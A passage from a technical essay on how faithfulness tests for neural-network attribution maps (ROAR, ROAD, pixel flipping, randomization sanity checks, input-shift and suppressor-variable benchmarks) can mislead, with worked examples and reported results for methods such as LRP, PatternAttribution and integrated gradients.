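ROAR's main weakness is that the retrained network is not the one the attribution map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy does not fall, the original network may have ignored the features, or other features may carry the same information.

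To show that retraining helps, they created data with 16 features, x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, and trained a linear model to predict whether z is positive. Only four entries of the vector a are nonzero, so the other twelve features carry no information about z. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with those twelve. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until 75 percent of the features were gone.

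But this example has the same structure as the two-feature model. The disturbance η enters all 16 features, and a linear model fitted to them uses the twelve uninformative ones to cancel it. Removing them lowers accuracy because the model relies on them. A retrained model cancels η with whatever features remain, which hides the original model's reliance on the removed ones. Hooker and colleagues call the twelve features unimportant because they carry no information about the label, but the features are important by the standard that favours (3, −2) over (1, 0). ROAR is therefore a better test of which features contain information than of how a particular network used them.

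### Holes that reveal the class

The shape of the removed area can reveal the class. Suppose a network classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A perfect map highlights the object, so the test cuts a hole on that side. A network retrained on these images can use the position of the hole to classify them, so its accuracy stays high and the perfect map scores poorly.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, which show where the removed pixels were but nothing of the image itself. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 85 percent for a network trained on the full images.

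They describe the problem using mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. With x′ for the damaged image, C for the class and M for the mask,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The test is meant to measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask. The third offsets it, but only if the mask is hard to recover from the damaged image. When all removed pixels have the same colour, the mask is easy to recover, so the third term is close to zero and information from the mask still leaks into the result.

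Rong and colleagues therefore fill in the removed pixels less conspicuously. They replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12. Because some neighbours may also be missing, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels at once. They then add a little random noise. They call the test that uses this method ROAD, for "remove and debias".

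They ranked eight methods under different conditions and computed the rank correlation between the rankings.

| Rankings compared | One fixed colour | Filling from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

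When removed pixels were filled with one fixed colour, the two removal orders gave unrelated rankings of the methods. One comparison, with retraining, tested four versions of integrated gradients. The SmoothGrad version ranked worst when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but best when the least relevant were removed first. With the new filling method, it ranked best in both orders.

ROAD leaves out retraining because it no longer changed the rankings much. Testing one method took about 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes. Leaving out retraining also removes ROAR's main weakness, because the test again runs on the network the map is supposed to explain.

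The evidence for ROAD is narrower than these figures suggest, because all eight methods tested were versions of integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation. The study therefore does not show how LRP or PatternAttribution would do. A correlation of about 0.6 between the two orders also leaves real differences. Rong and colleagues suggest that complete agreement may not even be desirable, since a method might be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels. Filling a large hole from its edges also produces a smooth patch that disrupts the network less than a grey block but still does not look like a natural image.

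### Blurring a map improves its result

ROAD left in place another bias, which comes from the shape of the removed area. In ROAR, Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered across the image. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) tested whether shape could matter by itself by removing half of each image in a set of bird photographs, without using a network to choose the pixels. Networks retrained on images missing random single pixels still reached 71 percent accuracy, while those retrained on images missing one random rectangle reached 28 percent. This is because a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours but not the contents of a large hole.

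Making a map's top-ranked pixels form larger clumps may be an easy way to improve its result. Song and colleagues did this by blurring existing maps or replacing each score with the highest score nearby. Both operations use only the map, so they cannot add information about the network. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. Using the highest nearby score lowered it in 74 and 76 comparisons, respectively. Some of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

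Even among unprocessed maps, smoothness accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the images and the share of pixels removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported the effect. The method it introduced did slightly worse in ROAR than Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps, but did about as well as they did after its maps were smoothed.

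The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Their maps may identify what the network uses, or they may score well only because the test then removes pixels in clumps. Song and colleagues expect similar problems in other removal tests. The experiment on VGG-16 could be one of them, since PatternAttribution's heatmaps look much clearer than the z rule's noisy ones. Summing the scores in each patch reduces some of that noise, but a map whose highest-scoring patches are adjacent may still have an advantage. Running the test on a blurred version of the z rule's map would show how much clumping matters.

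### Separating the removal strategy from the ranking

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, show how much can depend on the removal strategy. They compared LRP, integrated gradients and the gradient using two ways to fill in the missing regions, either copying them from a random training image or generating them with a diffusion model.

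| Filling | Removal order | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random training image | most relevant first | integrated gradients | LRP | gradient |
| Random training image | least relevant first | LRP | gradient | integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | most relevant first | LRP | gradient | integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | least relevant first | integrated gradients | LRP | gradient |

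LRP never comes last, and it beats the gradient every time, as it did in the original test by Samek and colleagues. Integrated gradients comes either first or last, depending on the setup, so anyone who wanted to promote it could pick one of two reasonable setups and report only that one. Blücher and colleagues note that people often use pixel flipping to show that a new method is better, usually with a single setup. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that people can manipulate a test's outcome through innocent-looking changes to its settings, and it proposes ranking methods across many settings.

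Blücher and colleagues compare removal strategies by removing regions in random order and averaging the probability that the network still assigns to the original class. A high average means the network can still recognize the damaged images. The kind of filling had the largest effect, with a typical variation of 0.188, followed by the number of regions (0.074), the choice of network (0.055) and the shape of the regions (0.037).

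People cannot judge by eye how much a filling disrupts a network. In a test of two ResNet-50 networks with different training, filling regions with the average colour stopped one from recognising the images. The other still recognised heavily covered images with confidence, because its training had made it insensitive to uniform patches.

Blücher and colleagues then combine the two removal orders. Let A_least and A_most be the average remaining score when the least or most relevant regions go first, and A_random the average for a random order. A map's advantage over chance is A_least − A_random in one order and A_random − A_most in the other. Adding them gives

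(A_least − A_random) + (A_random − A_most) = A_least − A_most

The random baseline depends heavily on the filling, but it cancels out. Blücher and colleagues call the result the symmetric relevance gain and report that it ranked methods consistently across 40 removal strategies.

Using both orders helps when the filling is so disruptive that even random removal destroys the prediction. Removing the most relevant regions first can then hardly destroy it any faster, so only removing the least relevant regions first separates good maps from bad ones. But consistent rankings can still be wrong, because the subtraction removes the overall effect of a filling but not a bias that helps one kind of map in both orders. For example, a blurry map would keep its advantage if whole objects were removed when the most relevant regions went first and left intact when the least relevant regions went first.

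### Vision transformers and language models

With vision transformers, one can leave patches out instead of choosing what to fill them with, as Blücher and colleagues point out. Tests of attribution methods don't always do this. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), which introduces a method called BiCAM, sets the 196 patches of an image to zero one by one. It measures faithfulness by the same difference between the two orders. The table shows its results on ImageNet, including those for attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, and AGCAM, which also uses gradients.

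| Method | Least relevant first | Most relevant first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.4739 | 0.2053 | 0.2685 |
| LRP | 0.5140 | 0.1736 | 0.3404 |
| AGCAM | 0.5298 | 0.1607 | 0.3691 |
| BiCAM | 0.5478 | 0.1654 | 0.3824 |

Higher scores are better when the least relevant patches are removed first, and lower scores are better when the most relevant patches are removed first. LRP does much better than attention rollout but worse than the two newer methods. BiCAM is best overall, but AGCAM does slightly better when the most relevant patches are removed first, so AGCAM would have ranked first in a paper that reported only that order.

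The order of removal also matters when comparing versions of LRP. *Revisiting LRP* tested its position-aware variant on three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT. The variant beat AttnLRP by an average of 3.97 points when the least relevant patches were removed first. When the most relevant were removed first, it fell behind in half the cases, though by no more than 1.2 points. *Always Keep Your Promises* claims state-of-the-art faithfulness for its own version of LRP.

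*HiLRP* ran the broadest of these comparisons, with 14 methods on ten networks. It found no earlier method reliable on every family of vision transformers. It also cast doubt on faithfulness correlation, a common measure that removes groups of features and checks whether the drop in output matches the sum of their scores. Its results were indistinguishable from noise for every combination of network and method where it could be computed.

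LRP did better in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which studies transformers that process data on gene activity in individual cells. Two of these models build on the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia. The study used a removal test to choose an attribution method, and LRP, with rules adapted to transformers, gave the most faithful rankings on every model. The features are genes, so the results may not carry over to ordinary text. Removing genes also has the same problem as covering parts of a photograph, because a cell with arbitrary genes masked may not resemble any cell the model saw in training.

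## Tests that randomize the network or shift the input

A feature-removal test changes the image but not the network. Other tests keep the image, change the network in a known way, and check whether the attribution map responds as it should. PatternAttribution had the best feature-removal result on VGG-16, but it fails the best-known of these other tests, which replaces the trained weights with random numbers. It passes another, which shifts every input by a constant.

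### Random weights and similar maps

Adebayo and colleagues used cascading randomization in their junco experiment. They randomized the weights of Inception v3 in 17 stages, from the output layer down, and computed a new map after each stage. In separate runs they randomized a single layer and kept the others as trained, to see how much the map depended on that layer.

To measure how similar two maps were, they used rank correlation, a comparison of edge directions called HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), and the structural similarity index, or SSIM. SSIM compares maps A and B one patch at a time:

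SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the mean score in a patch, σ² is the variance, and σ_AB is the covariance between the two patches. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical patches get a value of 1. If two patches have the same mean, a variance of 1 each and a covariance of 0.5, the value is about 0.5. If their scores are unrelated, the value is close to 0.

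The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, though a bug in the code exaggerated the result for early layers. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge because the outline of the bird stayed visible after several stages of randomization. Both methods multiply by the image, and an image multiplied by random numbers still shows its outline. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute scores, but for signed scores it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

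Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the training images. Networks trained this way learn nothing general about what a handwritten 0 looks like. The Guided Backpropagation map still gave positive scores to most of the digit, while the gradient map changed substantially. They compare the test to assigning random diagnoses to CT scans. If an explanation stayed the same after that, it could not have been about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

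Sundararajan and Taly, two of the developers of integrated gradients, defended the method in *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. The workshop paper had found rank correlations near 1 between maps from the trained and randomized networks on handwritten digits. But nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black reference input, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of 0 whatever the network does. The two maps are therefore identical on most pixels. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two vectors have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries are zero and the rest are random positive numbers.

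When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between absolute scores dropped sharply once they randomized the output layer, then levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated random vectors gives two results with a similar correlation, 0.424. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to 0. This is good evidence that integrated gradients scores depend on the trained weights. However, heatmaps of absolute scores can still look alike for a trained and a random network, and Sundararajan and Taly agree that such displays need more work.

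### The same map for a cat and a dog

Sixt and colleagues extended the test to a much larger set of modified backpropagation methods. They used a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They computed maps for 200 validation images with code from iNNvestigate and DeepLIFT's own package.

Their random-logit test leaves the network intact and compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. Since each logit determines the score of a different class, the maps should differ. For most modified backpropagation methods they were nearly identical, with an SSIM very close to 1. For the other methods, SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8.

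In one example, Sixt and colleagues used LRP with the z-plus rule to explain two VGG-16 logits, "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", for the same photograph. After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the differences over the whole image added up to 0.000371, so the explanation for the cat was almost the same as the one for the dog.

Cascading randomization divided the methods in the same way. Deep Taylor decomposition, LRP with the usual alpha-beta settings, PatternAttribution, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation all failed. Randomizing the last layer of VGG-16 reversed the signs of the PatternAttribution map but otherwise left the picture the same. DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method to pass. LRP's z rule also passed, but Sixt and colleagues count it as a gradient method because it gives the same map as gradient times input on such networks.

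### Why later layers lose their influence

At each layer, the z-plus rule multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix of shares, none of which is negative. Suppose every layer has two neurons and the matrix has rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). The first neuron then sends 70 percent of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30 percent to the second. The second neuron sends 40 and 60 percent. Relevance starts as (1, 0) to explain one class and as (0, 1) to explain the other.

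| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) | Difference per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

Each layer keeps only 30 percent of the remaining difference. After five layers, the two classes have almost the same map, although they started with nothing in common.

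Sixt and colleagues proved a general version of this. Take a sequence of non-negative matrices A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on that approaches a limit, and assume that the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The product of the matrices then approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form

C = c · γᵀ

for two fixed vectors c and γ. Multiplying C by any vector v gives c · (γᵀv), which is the vector c times a single number. Whatever relevance enters at the top, the map at the bottom has the same pattern, c, and only its overall strength or sign can change. Rescaling the heatmap hides even the change in strength.

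The proof tracks the angles between the columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each column with a mixture of the existing columns, with non-negative weights. Each mixture lies between the columns it combines, so the largest angle between columns cannot grow. The assumptions about the limit ensure that this angle shrinks to zero.

The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, but VGG-16 has 16, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with sizes based on VGG-16. After seven multiplications, the product's columns pointed in the same direction to within rounding error. In the simulation, each filter covers a single position. Filters in a real convolutional layer cover neighbouring positions and mix relevance between them only gradually, so convergence is slower across the whole image than within one position.

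The shares also depend on the image, because the z-plus rule computes them from the neurons' outputs. Different photographs still produce different maps. Because the early layers respond to outlines, a map can trace the cat's outline convincingly while containing almost no information about which class the later layers predicted.

### The case against PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Patterns can have negative entries, so the theorem doesn't apply to PatternNet. Sixt and colleagues give a different argument, which starts from the formula for the pattern. If a neuron's output is the product of its filter w with its input h, the pattern becomes

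a = cov[h]w / (wᵀ cov[h]w)

where cov[h] is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. This is close to one step of power iteration, a standard procedure for finding the direction in which data vary most. Power iteration multiplies a vector by the covariance matrix, rescales the result and repeats. Whatever vector it starts from, it almost always ends up at the direction of greatest variation, so even one step tends to bring different filters closer together.

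A single step can have a strong effect, as the earlier example with the four data points (3, 2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (−3, −2) shows. Their covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). A neuron with the filter (1, 0) gets the pattern (1, 0.8), and a neuron with the filter (0, 1) gets (1, 1). Although the filters are at right angles, the patterns are only about six degrees apart, so PatternNet would send nearly the same picture back from both neurons.

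Sixt and colleagues checked this on VGG-16 using singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. In almost every layer, the patterns' largest singular value was more than six times the second largest, so multiplying by the patterns pushes most vectors toward one direction. They concede that this could be desirable for PatternNet, which is meant to recover the signal in the data.

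The theoretical case against PatternAttribution is weaker. PatternAttribution multiplies each pattern entry by the matching weight, and Sixt and colleagues could not prove that the resulting matrices must converge to rank 1. They found that the largest singular value stood out more than it did for the weights alone, and that in some layers the strongest directions of neighbouring matrices lined up, which speeds up convergence. Both findings came from a single set of fitted patterns.

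Negative entries can prevent convergence. The matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) rotates vectors, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) stay at right angles after any number of applications. But with rows (0.7, −0.4) and (−0.3, 0.6), five applications turn (1, 0) into about (0.572, −0.428) and (0, 1) into about (−0.570, 0.430). On a heatmap, these two results would look like the same picture with red and blue swapped, much like the PatternAttribution maps before and after Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer.

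### Measuring the loss layer by layer

To see where the information disappears, Sixt and colleagues developed a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They left the network's weights unchanged and replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with one random vector, then with another. They sent both vectors back through the network and compared their directions at every layer. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. If unrelated vectors end up pointing the same way, the layers above can no longer affect what the map looks like. The researchers used five random vectors for each of the 200 images.

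On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, every method reached a median similarity of at least 0.99 except DeepLIFT, the z rule and, in part, LRP with α = 5 and β = 4. That version of LRP converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy, and it still converged considerably on ResNet-50. The z-plus rule and PatternNet were among the fastest to converge. PatternAttribution converged more slowly, but still exponentially. The z-plus rule reached a median above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network, so depth isn't the only cause of convergence.

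DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other as they pass through a layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicted. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the original comparison because they changed only one part of the method.

Composite LRP, which uses the z or epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones, solves only part of the problem. On VGG-16, its maps changed when Sixt and colleagues randomized the weights, but the fully connected layers could only make the map stronger or weaker in different parts of the image, not change the details it highlighted. This may be enough to show whether a network used the left or right side of a photograph, but not which features of an animal's face led to the prediction.

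On ResNet-50, composite LRP still converged across the whole image. That network has only one fully connected layer, and the layer below it averages over all positions, so every position receives the same information from above. The last convolutional layers work on a seven-by-seven grid, so relevance mixes easily across the image. Two other remedies subtract the relevance of competing classes. They made maps more sensitive to the class, but Sixt and colleagues found that they did not remove the underlying convergence.

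Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, which may explain why so few people had noticed the problem. It may also explain why PatternAttribution did so well in pixel flipping. Kindermans and Schütt's team tested it on the class that VGG-16 had predicted, and a map that highlights the main object will mark the right patches for removal even if it would highlight the same object for any other class. Sixt and colleagues mention scans of Alzheimer's patients as a case where the problem might do little harm, since local features can be enough to predict the disease and the scans contain no evidence for competing classes.

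### Noise and surviving structure

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that high similarity after randomization is not always a fault. They ran randomization and removal tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with three networks. In the removal test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with a blurred copy. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in the removal test, although they did worse in the randomization test.

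One reason for the discrepancy is that noisy maps score well on SSIM. If two maps are unrelated noise, the covariance in the formula is zero and SSIM is close to its best possible value, even though neither map contains any information about the network. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they can pass the test partly for that reason. A low SSIM therefore can't show whether a map changed because the network did or because the map was noisy to begin with.

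The other reason is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake in the image, the patch can't affect any later layer, whether that layer's weights are trained or random. A faithful map should give the lake a score near zero before and after randomization, which makes the maps similar. Binder and colleagues randomized the upper layers of VGG-16 with five different sets of random weights and found that LRP kept highlighting outlines such as those of a fish and a flagstick, while the water and grass stayed blank.

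Strong activations also tend to remain important under random weights. Binder and colleagues calculated how likely weak activations are to outweigh strong ones when they all feed into one neuron. If there are equal numbers of each and the strong ones are five times as large, their formula gives a probability of about 6 percent that the weak ones contribute more in total, given that the strong ones' total is positive. Residual connections preserve even more of the signal. In ResNet-34, the residual connection carried most of the signal around one late layer, so randomizing that layer left the logits strongly correlated with their original values, and an attribution map that changed completely would have been wrong.

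Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass. In the abstract of their preprint, they wrote that people often overestimate the test and treat it as the only criterion. In the abstract of the version published in 2023, they wrote more mildly that the test can be overinterpreted.

These objections weaken comparisons based on small differences in SSIM, but they don't overturn the main finding of Sixt and colleagues. The bias toward noise makes the test too easy for some methods, but it doesn't explain why others fail. Neither the random-logit test nor cosine similarity convergence uses random weights, and cosine similarity convergence doesn't use SSIM either. The argument about the lake still applies in part, because the maps for "cat" and "dog" depend on the same lower layers and should both leave out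 whatever those layers don't respond to. But those layers respond to both animals, so in a photograph of a cat and a dog, a faithful map should still differ between the two classes.

### When the task hides the difference

The choice of images can also make a method look insensitive to randomizing the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A trained network relies on the digit, and a random one may react to it too, so similar maps for the two networks could both be right.

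They call this confounding, where a common cause makes two things appear related or hides a relationship between them. The task determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses. They argue that the test should average over several tasks, including artificial ones, to separate the effect of the network from that of the task. For one artificial task, they removed the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. On whole digits, the Guided Backpropagation map for this network differed clearly from the map for a random one.

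For another task, they placed a photograph from one group of classes beside a photograph from a second group, such as an espresso beside a baboon. The correct label was always the class from the first group, so the network had to find the espresso and ignore the baboon. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 to an accuracy of about 77 percent. In the published examples, both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. With a random network, or one without the fine-tuning, the two methods highlighted both photographs.

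Guided Backpropagation therefore does not always ignore the network, although the junco maps might suggest that it does. This result is still compatible with that of Sixt and colleagues, because Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that differed in many layers, and a map that depends only on early layers will change if training changed those layers. They did not use one network to produce maps for both the espresso and the baboon. They also tested only two methods, neither LRP nor PatternAttribution, and relied on example maps. Since both methods passed, they suspect that the requirement is too weak to help people choose between methods.

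### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) proposes two new versions of the parameter-randomization test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages the results over noisy copies of the input to reduce the influence of noise in the maps. Efficient MPRT randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of using a similarity measure such as SSIM. The reasoning is that a random network should produce a more disordered explanation. In the workshop version, Hedström et al. (2023) report that both changes made the test more reliable.

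A map that is noisy from the start has little room to become more complex, so noise should no longer improve a map's score under Efficient MPRT. But the test compares the trained network only with a fully random one, so it is not designed to detect the fault that Sixt and colleagues found. A map that depended only on the first few layers would still change, because full randomization changes those layers too.

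The outcome can still depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, by randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16. Rank correlation was about 1.00 and HOG similarity about 0.99, so by those measures the map hardly changed. SSIM was between 0.45 and 0.56, which suggests a large change. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and reports HOG similarity and the rank correlation of absolute scores. This doesn't avoid all the problems, because absolute scores drop the signs, which Binder and colleagues also recommend keeping.

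Sources also disagree on what the test measures. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, classifies it as a test of fidelity, whereas the Quantus toolkit treats randomization and faithfulness as separate categories. Sarpong and Commey call passing it necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass without giving users any information they need.

### Adding a constant to every input

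In the parameter-randomization test, the network changes and the map should change with it. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, designed a test in which the map should stay the same. They add a constant m to every input and correct the biases of the first layer to cancel it:

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

Each first-layer neuron then computes w·(x + m) + b₁ − w·m, which equals w·x + b₁, its original value. All later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the outputs and gradients don't change. Kindermans and colleagues tried this on a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons that classified handwritten digits with 98.3 percent accuracy. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. They later used a checkered pattern as the constant instead.

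| Method | Shift of −1 | Checkered shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet | same map | same map |
| Gradient times input, LRP's z rule | different map | different map |
| Integrated gradients, reference of zero | different map | different map |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | same map | different map |
| PatternAttribution | same map | same map |

SmoothGrad inherits the result of whichever method it averages.

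In the two-feature model with weights (1, −1) and input (3, 2), gradient times input gives scores of (3, −2). Adding 10 to the first feature and subtracting 10 from the bias leaves the output at 1 but changes the scores to (13, −2). Such a shift can also put a chosen picture into the map. Since the gradient stays the same, one can choose the constant so that gradient times shifted input gives any desired value wherever the gradient is not zero. Kindermans and colleagues did this with a hand-drawn cat.

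PatternAttribution's scores stay at (1, 0) because it estimates the pattern from a covariance, and adding a constant to a feature doesn't change its covariance with the output. This argument holds fully only for the one-pattern estimator. The two-component formula subtracts E₊[x]·E[y], which combines an average over active cases with an average over all cases, so a shift of m adds m·(E₊[y] − E[y]) to its numerator. Kindermans and colleagues nevertheless found identical PatternAttribution maps for both digit networks. Most of these researchers had also developed PatternAttribution, so they were testing a property on which their own method was likely to do well.

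A method can fail the shift test and still be faithful. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a reference of zero is black, but with values from −1 to 0, it is white. The two maps measure the output against different reference images, so they should differ. Integrated gradients would also pass with the checkered shift if one added the same pattern to the black reference. The danger is that users may not know which reference they have chosen, especially with gradient times input or LRP's z rule, which have the reference built in. Passing proves little by itself, since Guided Backpropagation passes and even a blank map would.

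### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker can manipulate a map without changing the network. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images in barely visible ways that kept the network's output about the same but changed the map to almost anything they wanted. In one example, the new map showed the words "this explanation was manipulated". They trace the weakness to the geometry of the network's function and propose ways to make maps more robust.

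Such attacks don't prove that the maps are unfaithful. If the gradient differs greatly between two images that look identical, an accurate gradient map must differ too. But a doctor could not rely on that map if someone else could have altered the scan. The network's owner can also manipulate the explanation. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows in theory that a model can be trained to give almost any explanation while its outputs on realistic data stay the same, because those outputs don't determine the gradient in directions that point away from the data.

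## Tests on data where the right answer is known

Some researchers create their own data so that they know which pixels differ between the classes. This gives them a correct map for comparison, which removal and randomization tests lack. In one such test, PatternNet and PatternAttribution beat every other method that explains single images, while LRP and deep Taylor decomposition highlighted pixels unrelated to the class. Whether that makes LRP's maps wrong depends on what counts as the right answer.

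### Suppressor variables in a medical test

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, built their test around suppressor variables, features like x₂ in the two-feature model that only help to cancel noise. They write that model in a more general form, with s for the signal and r for the distractor:

x₁ = a₁·s + d₁·r, x₂ = d₂·r, y = s

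The weights that recover y exactly are 1/a₁ for the first feature and −d₁/(a₁d₂) for the second. If all three constants are 1, the weights are (1, −1). If d₂ is 0.1 instead, they are (1, −10), so the suppressor's weight is ten times as large in magnitude as that of the only feature that carries information about the target.

In one medical example, a physiological marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex affects the model's output. A clinician who sees sex highlighted may conclude that it is linked to the disease. A clinician who knows that it isn't may mistakenly distrust a model that works well.

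### Blobs in an eight-by-eight image

Wilming and colleagues extended this example to images of 64 pixels:

x = λ₁·a·y + λ₂·d·r + λ₃·noise

Here y is the class, 1 or −1, and r is a random number unrelated to y. The signal pattern a has two blobs on the left of the image, one at the top and one at the bottom. The distractor pattern d has two blobs at the top, one on the left and one on the right. The patterns overlap in the upper left corner, so a classifier can use the upper right corner, which alone reveals nothing about the class, to remove the distractor from the upper left. The right answer is the set of pixels where a is not zero.

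The signal's weight, λ₁, ranged from 0 to 0.08, and the distractor and the noise shared the rest equally. Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images for each value of λ₁, with 800 images for training and 200 for evaluation. They used linear classifiers, the best possible kind for such data. For LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and the pattern methods, they used a one-layer network as the classifier and code from iNNvestigate. At the highest value of λ₁, the classifiers were almost perfect.

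One of the two measures is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel has a higher absolute score than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Suppose two important pixels have absolute scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three unimportant ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The important pixel has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

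The other measure is precision at 90 percent specificity. Specificity is the share of unimportant pixels that fall below a threshold. Wilming and colleagues set the threshold as low as possible while keeping specificity at 90 percent or more, then measured precision, the share of pixels above the threshold that are important. If an image had 24 important and 40 unimportant pixels, up to four unimportant ones could be above the threshold. If those four and twelve important ones were above it, precision would be 12/16, or 75 percent. They chose a high threshold because a model may use only some of the important pixels, and they did not want to penalise a map for leaving out the others.

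PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored highest on single images at both medium and high signal levels, followed by the gradient. LRP did moderately well, and deep Taylor's results varied widely. In the example maps, LRP and deep Taylor still highlighted the right half of the image at the highest signal level. When Wilming and colleagues averaged the maps over all images, LRP gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which contains only distractor, than to the lower left, which contains only signal. LIME's AUROC levelled off at around 0.6. The problem got worse in a harder version without the lower left blob, where a classifier depends more on the suppressor.

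The pattern methods had an advantage in this test. With linear data, the important pixels are those that covary with the class. PatternNet computes each pixel's covariance with the model's output, which is nearly the same thing for an accurate classifier. The result confirms that the formula works on noisy data, but it is hardly independent evidence that the formula measures the right quantity. Stefan Haufe, who developed the formula for linear models of brain recordings, helped design the benchmark, as did Klaus-Robert Müller, who had worked on both LRP and the pattern methods.

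Wilming and colleagues also noticed that the highest-scoring maps "barely resemble" the image they are supposed to explain. They suspect that statistics of the whole training set dominate these maps. This must happen in a one-layer network, because any two images that activate the same output neuron get the same PatternAttribution map, apart from its strength. The benchmark cannot penalize this, since the correct answer is also the same for every image.

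### Related to the target or used by the model

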